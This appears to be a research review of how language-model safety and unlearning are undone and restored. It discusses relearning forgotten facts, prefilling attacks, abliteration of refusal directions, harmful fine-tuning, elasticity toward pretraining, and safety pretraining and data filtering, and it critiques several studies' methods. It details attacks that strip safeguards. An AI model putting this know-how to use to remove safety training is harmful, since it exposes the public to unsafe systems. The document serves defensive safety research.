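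Suppose erasure moved two weights along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A recovery change of (−0.7, −0.7) has a length of 0.99, of which 0.98 lies along that line, a fraction of 0.99. For a change of (−1, 0), the fraction would be only 0.6. In the networks, the average fraction was between 0.91 and 1.00 for every kind of retraining, compared with about 0.42 expected for random changes to the four weights of a clause. Kodama and colleagues conclude that recovery reverses the erasure.

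That rules out random drift, but it may not show that the network was returning to a remembered state. The inputs in a clause all play the same role, so almost any training might raise or lower their weights by similar amounts. Erasure and recovery would then lie along the same line whatever the network had learned before. The fractions were also high for clauses that nobody had erased, which fits this explanation. Measuring the same fraction in a network that had never learned the clause would help settle the question.

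### Sentence form and the speed of recovery

Relearning speed also depends on the retraining text, but using text on the same topic as the forgotten knowledge appears to help less than an earlier benchmark suggested. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that the benchmark's on-topic datasets were larger and so gave the model more training steps. When they equalised the steps and took each model's best result, most of on-topic text's advantage disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, meaningless Latin filler text worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

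They then tested the effects of topic and sentence form separately, using a Llama-2 7B chat model that had learned facts about 200 fictional authors. After unlearning ten of them, the model was retrained and tested on whether it could give their full names again. One retraining set contained other questions about those ten authors, such as what genre they wrote in. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded almost the same as the test questions. The table shows how often the model recovered a forgotten name.

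| Retraining steps | Same authors, different questions | Different authors, same question |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

The test set was small, but the pattern recurred with other unlearning methods and another model. It also appeared with knowledge from pretraining. Questions about Frodo Baggins and Sherlock Holmes restored a model's answers about Harry Potter. Passages about Harry Potter had little effect, even though they contained answers to half of the test questions.

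Unlearned knowledge returns quickly, apparently because unlearning mostly suppresses the wording of an answer. When Yoon and colleagues supplied the opening of the answer, "The full name of the fictitious author born in...", up to the name, the unlearned model gave the correct name 90% of the time. This is the prefilling attack applied to a fact instead of a harmful answer. Retraining on the same kind of sentence restores the wording, and the model can then give the name again. When the researchers rephrased the questions in many ways before unlearning, the model forgot the names themselves, and after enough training, supplying the opening no longer recovered them.

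The finding makes the speed of relearning weaker evidence of how much knowledge is left, because the same unlearned model can seem to have lost everything or almost nothing depending on how the retraining sentences are phrased. It does not undermine the claim that the knowledge survived. A control model that had never learned about the ten authors never produced any of their names, whichever set it trained on.

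Refusals are especially prone to this problem because they are so uniform. Ten new refusals that begin with "I cannot" closely match the thousands in a model's original safety training, so they may work partly by restoring familiar wording. Repeating Huang and colleagues' relearning experiment with refusals phrased in unfamiliar ways would show how much the speed of relearning depends on wording. Wording is probably not the whole explanation, since *Safety at One Shot* restored safety in some models with a reply that was barely a refusal.

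Yoon and colleagues also compared unlearning with safety training as ways to hide the authors' names. Models trained to say they did not know, either directly or through DPO, stopped giving the names sooner than the unlearned models did. However, these safety-trained models recovered almost completely within a few steps of retraining, while the unlearned models recovered less. Training a model to refuse can apparently leave the underlying knowledge almost intact.

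### Recovery without relearning

Relearning experiments leave some doubt about how much the new training contributed, so evidence obtained without changing the weights is valuable. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, found that unlearned models pay less attention to the words in a question that had most influenced the original model's answer. They added a sentence telling the model to focus on those words. Averaged over six unlearning methods, this recovered 51.2% of forgotten answers about news articles and 30.7% about the Harry Potter books. They tried several sets of words for each question, so some correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but guessing can't explain all the recovered answers about news.

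*Probing Knowledge Recovery in Unlearned Models*, a small individual project, tested whether unlearning only teaches a model to refuse, using versions of Llama 3 8B that had unlearned hazardous biology. In the one version with a clean refusal direction, deleting that direction cut refusals from 98% to zero but did not improve the model's answers about biology, so refusal was not what hid the knowledge, at least in that version.

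Training on school mathematics had a much larger effect. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from 28.1% to 69.5% in the version unlearned with RMU, close to the original model's 73.2%. Mathematics problems contain no biology, so the biology knowledge must have survived unlearning. However, multiple-choice scores can exaggerate how usable that knowledge is. When the project deleted a different direction, one that separated the unlearned models from the original, scores also rose, but only 40% to 47% of the newly correct answers came with reasoning that supported them.

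### From facts to refusal

These experiments work because a model can't reliably guess the facts. An invented author's name or birth year is arbitrary, and the model must store each one separately. If 100 people were born in random years of the same century, storing their birth years takes about 6.6 bits each, or more than 660 bits in total. A model that produces them correctly without seeing them in the retraining data must have stored them earlier.

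Learning to refuse may require very little new information. Base models already recognise harmful requests and can continue a refusal, so they may only need to learn one simple rule, which is to refuse harmful requests.

The same relearning speed can therefore mean different things in the two cases. When an unlearned model regains Korean much faster than the oracle learns it, the difference shows that much of the knowledge survived. When a stripped model regains refusal in ten examples, the speed might not be evidence that any safety training survived, because any model might learn such a simple rule that quickly. Even if stripped and base models learned equally fast, the old safety training could still be intact, because the task is so easy for both models that there is no room for a measurable speedup.

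Deeb and Roger say that their method of holding some items back from retraining cannot test abilities such as coding, because practice on some problems helps with others. The same limit applies to refusal, since a model can generalise from one kind of harmful request to another.

Researchers could make refusal more like a set of facts by teaching a model arbitrary refusals. For example, they could invent 200 people, choose 100 at random, and train an instruct model to refuse harmless questions about those 100 while answering questions about the others. After removing the refusals, they would retrain the model to refuse questions about 50 of the 100. If it also began refusing questions about the other 50, but still answered questions about the people it was never trained to refuse, the original training must have survived, because no general rule separates the two groups. The result might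 not apply to ordinary safety training, since a model could store an arbitrary list differently from a rule about harm.

Lee and colleagues' design also suggests a better control for experiments on ordinary refusal. Researchers could train a base model to imitate a stripped model's answers, then train both models on the same safety examples. The imitator would follow instructions and comply with harmful requests much as the stripped model does, but would have had no earlier safety training. If the stripped model still relearned refusal faster, its visible behaviour could not explain the difference.

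Even this control could be contaminated. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* cites evidence that a teacher can pass hidden traits to a student through seemingly unrelated text when both started from the same weights. That condition would usually hold here, because a stripped model is usually trained from the same base model that would imitate it. Any safety training passed on this way would make the imitator learn faster, so the stripped model's savings would look too small. A randomly initialised student would avoid the problem, but training it would take an amount of compute closer to that of pretraining.

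## What pretraining contributes to safety and to its loss

When a model learns to refuse again after its safety training has been removed, some of what it recovers may have come from pretraining rather than safety training. Base models already recognise harmful requests almost as well as instruct models, and many base models refuse some of these requests. Pretraining may also help explain why safety is so easy to lose, if later training tends to pull a model back towards what it learned first.

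### Refusal before safety training

In a 2024 test, three base models (Qwen1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused only about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random. The base models' exact refusal rate matters less than the gap between harmful and harmless requests, because the test counted stock refusal phrases and small changes to a prompt can greatly change what a base model writes.

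In Qwen and Gemma, refusal depended on the same direction in the model's activations before and after chat training. Removing the chat model's refusal direction from the base model's activations almost ended the base model's refusals, and adding it made the base model refuse many more requests, including harmless ones. Chat training seems to have strengthened a refusal mechanism that these models already had.

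Adding the direction to LLaMA 1 still produced refusals, but, unlike in the other models, deleting it from the base model hardly changed how often the model refused. The base model's refusals were short and blunt, while the chat version's were long and moralising. LLaMA 1's pretraining text predates ChatGPT, whereas that of newer models may include many chatbot refusals from the web. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, which could explain the difference just as well.

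Some models labeled "base" have had training beyond pretraining. Huang and colleagues left Qwen3-8B-Base out of their safety tests because the released version already includes safety alignment. The result for Qwen and Gemma does not hold for every base model, since Labunets found no direction in the OLMo-2 base model whose deletion mattered.

When the base model already uses the refusal direction, a re-aligned model could rebuild that direction from what it learned in pretraining, whether or not its safety training survived. Abliteration also removes more than safety training from these models, because the direction it deletes was already in use before that training.

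### Elasticity and the size of a dataset

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text. An ideal code can store a token to which the model gives probability p in −log₂(p) bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Better prediction therefore means better compression, and training on several datasets amounts to finding one code for all of them.

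A model of limited size cannot fit every dataset perfectly, and it saves the most space by fitting the largest one well. Now suppose that a little new data disturbs the model. Ji and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that its fit to the older datasets gets worse in inverse proportion to their size:

size of dataset × change in KL divergence from that dataset ≈ the same for every dataset

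They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, a disturbance that moves the model 0.001 away from the pretraining data moves it about 1 away from the alignment data.

The proof treats the model as if it had learned from all the datasets together, so it ignores the order of training, which matters a great deal in practice. Ten safety examples can make a model refuse again after it has trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, which could not happen if a dataset's influence depended only on its size. The proof also assumes a particular statistical form for the data, which Ji and colleagues call the main limitation of their theory. I trust the theory's predictions more than I trust it as an explanation.

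One hypothesis predicts that pretrained models resist alignment, so moving a model away from its pretrained behaviour is harder than moving it back. It also predicts that aligned models rebound towards their pretrained behaviour, and that those with more safety training lose their safety faster.

### Testing resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models on a dataset split into three equal parts and saved a checkpoint after each part. They collected each checkpoint's answers to new prompts, then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones (forward alignment) and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones (inverse alignment). The table compares the training losses for the first and third checkpoints.

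| Base model | Alpaca, forward | Alpaca, inverse | BeaverTails, forward | BeaverTails, inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.235 | 0.167 | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.235 | 0.184 | 0.261 | 0.246 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.271 | 0.228 |

The inverse loss was lower in all 27 comparisons, which covered three datasets and three pairs of checkpoints. But some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

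A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that a model can return to its earlier behaviour more easily, because loss depends partly on how predictable the answers are. If early checkpoints write plainer or more repetitive answers, any model will reach a lower loss on them. It would have been a cleaner test to train both checkpoints on the same independent text and count the steps each needs to reach the other's behaviour.

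In the rebound experiment, Ji and colleagues measured behaviour directly by training Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than those trained on fewer. The decline then slowed, as the theory predicts for a model already close to its pretrained behaviour. The same pattern appeared when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

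The initial fall was also steeper in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) and in later checkpoints of TinyLlama, trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. Ji and colleagues take the TinyLlama result to mean that more pretraining pulls harder. But *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) describes "catastrophic overtraining", in which very long pretraining leaves a model harder to adapt and more fragile when its weights change. This fragility is another possible reason for the result, since a fragile model would also lose its safety quickly, without being drawn towards anything.

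### A pull towards pretraining or away from the present

Huang and colleagues also tested rebound in their experiments on relearning speed. They found that safety-trained models returned quickly to their starting level regardless of how long the safety training had lasted. This supports rebound, but doesn't clearly support the claim that more safety training makes rebound faster.

They also found rebound in the opposite direction. Models that had learned broadly bad behaviour lost most of it after a few steps on harmless data. Their theory accounts for this without any term for the size of the pretraining data. In its simplest form,

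rebound = harmful share × sum of harmful(v)² − safe share × sum of safe(v)²

where the shares are those of the model's harmful and safe answers, and harmful(v) and safe(v) are the probabilities of token v within each kind. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are safe and all of those open with "I", while its harmful answers are spread evenly over five openings. The two sums are 1 and 0.2, and the rebound is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 1, or −0.88, which pushes the model towards harm. With the roles reversed it is +0.88, which pushes the model towards safety. In this account a model is easy to move out of any state that is both dominant and uniform, whatever it learned in pretraining.

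Either theory could explain part of a fast repair. In *Safety at One Shot*, the Llama-2 chat model with its safety removed was more harmful than its base model had been in tests by Qi and colleagues. A single safety example then made it safe. The tests differ, but returning to the base model's level of harmfulness would explain only the first part of that recovery.

Measuring where fine-tuning moves a model tests elasticity more directly. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two instruct models on 3,000 harmless examples from Dolly, chosen by the size of each example's gradient. They then measured each fine-tuned model's KL divergence from its base model and from the original instruct model.

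| Model and examples | Divergence from base | Divergence from instruct | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, moderate gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, moderate gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

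Training on examples with large gradients left both models closer to their base versions and less safe, as elasticity predicts. But the Llama model was still much closer to its instruct version than to its base version when its safety declined, so a model can lose refusals without moving far toward its base version.

The large gradients came mostly from tasks with very short answers, which clash with a chat model's wordy style. So some of the movement towards the base model may be a loss of chat style, with refusal lost alongside it. Bach and colleagues also checked whether these gradients pointed from the instruct model's weights towards the base model's. They found modest correlations (0.18 to 0.41) in the final layer and none in the middle layers. They call this evidence preliminary, which seems right.

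### Putting safety into the pretraining data

If the effects of pretraining last, safety might last longer when it starts during pretraining. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Pretraining* with models of 1.7 billion weights. They scored web text for harm and kept the harmless part. A language model rewrote moderately harmful text with context and warnings. It turned the worst text into dialogues in which someone refuses a request and educational pieces about why such requests are wrong. They also inserted a special tag throughout unsafe text so that the model would learn to mark it.

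Before any instruction training, attacks succeeded 44% of the time against a standard base model and 11% of the time against the safety-pretrained one. After both models were trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, nearly all attacks failed against either. Their attack success rates differed again after harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after harmless fine-tuning |
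|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Harmless text only | 43.8% |
| Harmless and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with tags | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. When they introduced the tags only during instruction training, attack success after the mathematics training was about 30%, so introducing them earlier contributed something that later training did not.

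Starting safety interventions earlier in pretraining is not always better, however. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, kept the same data sources and started the interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of the pretraining tokens. With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% or 60% often gave the most robust models, especially after harmless fine-tuning. Starting at 0% made models easier to steer towards safe answers and made harmful and harmless text easier for a linear probe to separate. A later start presumably means less safety data, so these results fit poorly with a theory in which the pull of a dataset depends on its size. They also show that a clearer internal separation of harmful and harmless text does not guarantee more durable safety.

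### Abliterating the safety-pretrained models

In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) abliterated six of the Safety Pretraining models and four ordinary instruct models. They gave each of the 20 systems, including the originals, 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and GPT-5 judged whether each response was a refusal.

| Pretraining data | Refusal of harmful prompts after abliteration |
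|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | Fell |
| Harmless text only | Fell |
| Harmless and rewritten text | Fell sharply, from the highest starting level |
| The same, with tags | Stayed high, with a small change |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | Fell less than without them |
| The same, with both | Stayed high, with the smallest change |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that refusal-only training is the most fragile and that combining methods spreads safety over more of the model. But none of the six models had refusal dialogues as its only safety data in pretraining. The dialogues were always added to filtered and rewritten text, and in that combination they helped. The closest case is the model pretrained on unfiltered text and trained to refuse afterwards, which did lose refusals. The model with the highest refusal rate before the edit was also among those whose refusals were easiest to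 remove.

With 50 harmful prompts, each answer changes the refusal rate by two percentage points, and a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The paper gives no error bars. Its judge, GPT-5, was reliable on the small sample that people checked. Its verdicts had a correlation of about 0.98 with those of two annotators, who labelled the answers to ten prompts from all 20 systems. The study counted only refusals and did not measure harm.

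The attack may have been weak. Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from the difference between average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Agnihotri and colleagues describe first subtracting each group's own average, which removes that difference, and then finding the direction of greatest variation. Suppose two harmful prompts give the activations (8, 4) and (8, 6), and two harmless ones give (2, 4) and (2, 6). The groups differ only in the first number. Subtracting each group's average turns both groups into (0, −1) and (0, 1), so the direction of greatest variation lies along the second number, which has nothing to do with harm.

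Real activations are less tidy, and the edit reduced refusals in several models, so it must have removed something relevant. But Qwen3 lost no refusals, although abliteration works well on earlier Qwen models. If the code followed the description, some of the models that seemed robust may have kept their refusal direction. Repeating the test with the standard direction, and then with several directions deleted together, would settle this with little compute.

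### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Filtering pretraining data works much better when the aim is to keep a model ignorant of particular facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. On multiple-choice questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone, the model trained with this filter scored 34.7%, compared with 43.2% for the unfiltered model and 25% for chance. General ability did not noticeably change.

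The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The researchers report that existing safeguards added after pretraining tend not to last more than a few dozen steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text also did not raise the filtered models' scores, though it quickly undid Circuit Breakers training. This fits the unlearning experiments, in which models recovered a suppressed skill faster than other models learned it for the first time.

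The filtered models' resistance is not refusal, since O'Brien and colleagues did not train them to decline anything. When a question came with a passage containing the answer, the models used it. Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. The researchers also point out that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not a high barrier for someone who already has the data and equipment. They think good training data would be the harder of the two to obtain.

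The same group also attacked one of Maini and colleagues' models, which was trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. It was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than the unfiltered version, and much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of compliance. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can keep a model from learning precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not propensities such as willingness to comply, which it can pick up almost anywhere. That would also explain why training only on harmless text did not help in *Safety Pretraining*.

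### Deeper safety or resistance to one attack

The models that combined rewritten text, refusals and tags kept more of their safety under two very different methods, harmless fine-tuning and a form of abliteration, though the abliteration result is shaky. The obvious missing test is deliberate fine-tuning on harmful answers, which O'Brien and colleagues ran on a filtered model, where the benefit was small, but not on the full combination.

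Early safety training has an advantage that later training cannot easily copy. If stripping removes what a model learned last, the model falls back on its pretraining. The base models in *Safety Pretraining* already differed (44% versus 11%) before they had learned to refuse anything, so an accidental loss of refusal would do less damage to a model with early safety training. But someone who trains that model on harmful answers can make it less safe than pretraining left it, and neither the elasticity experiments nor the pretraining studies give much reason to think that this would take long.
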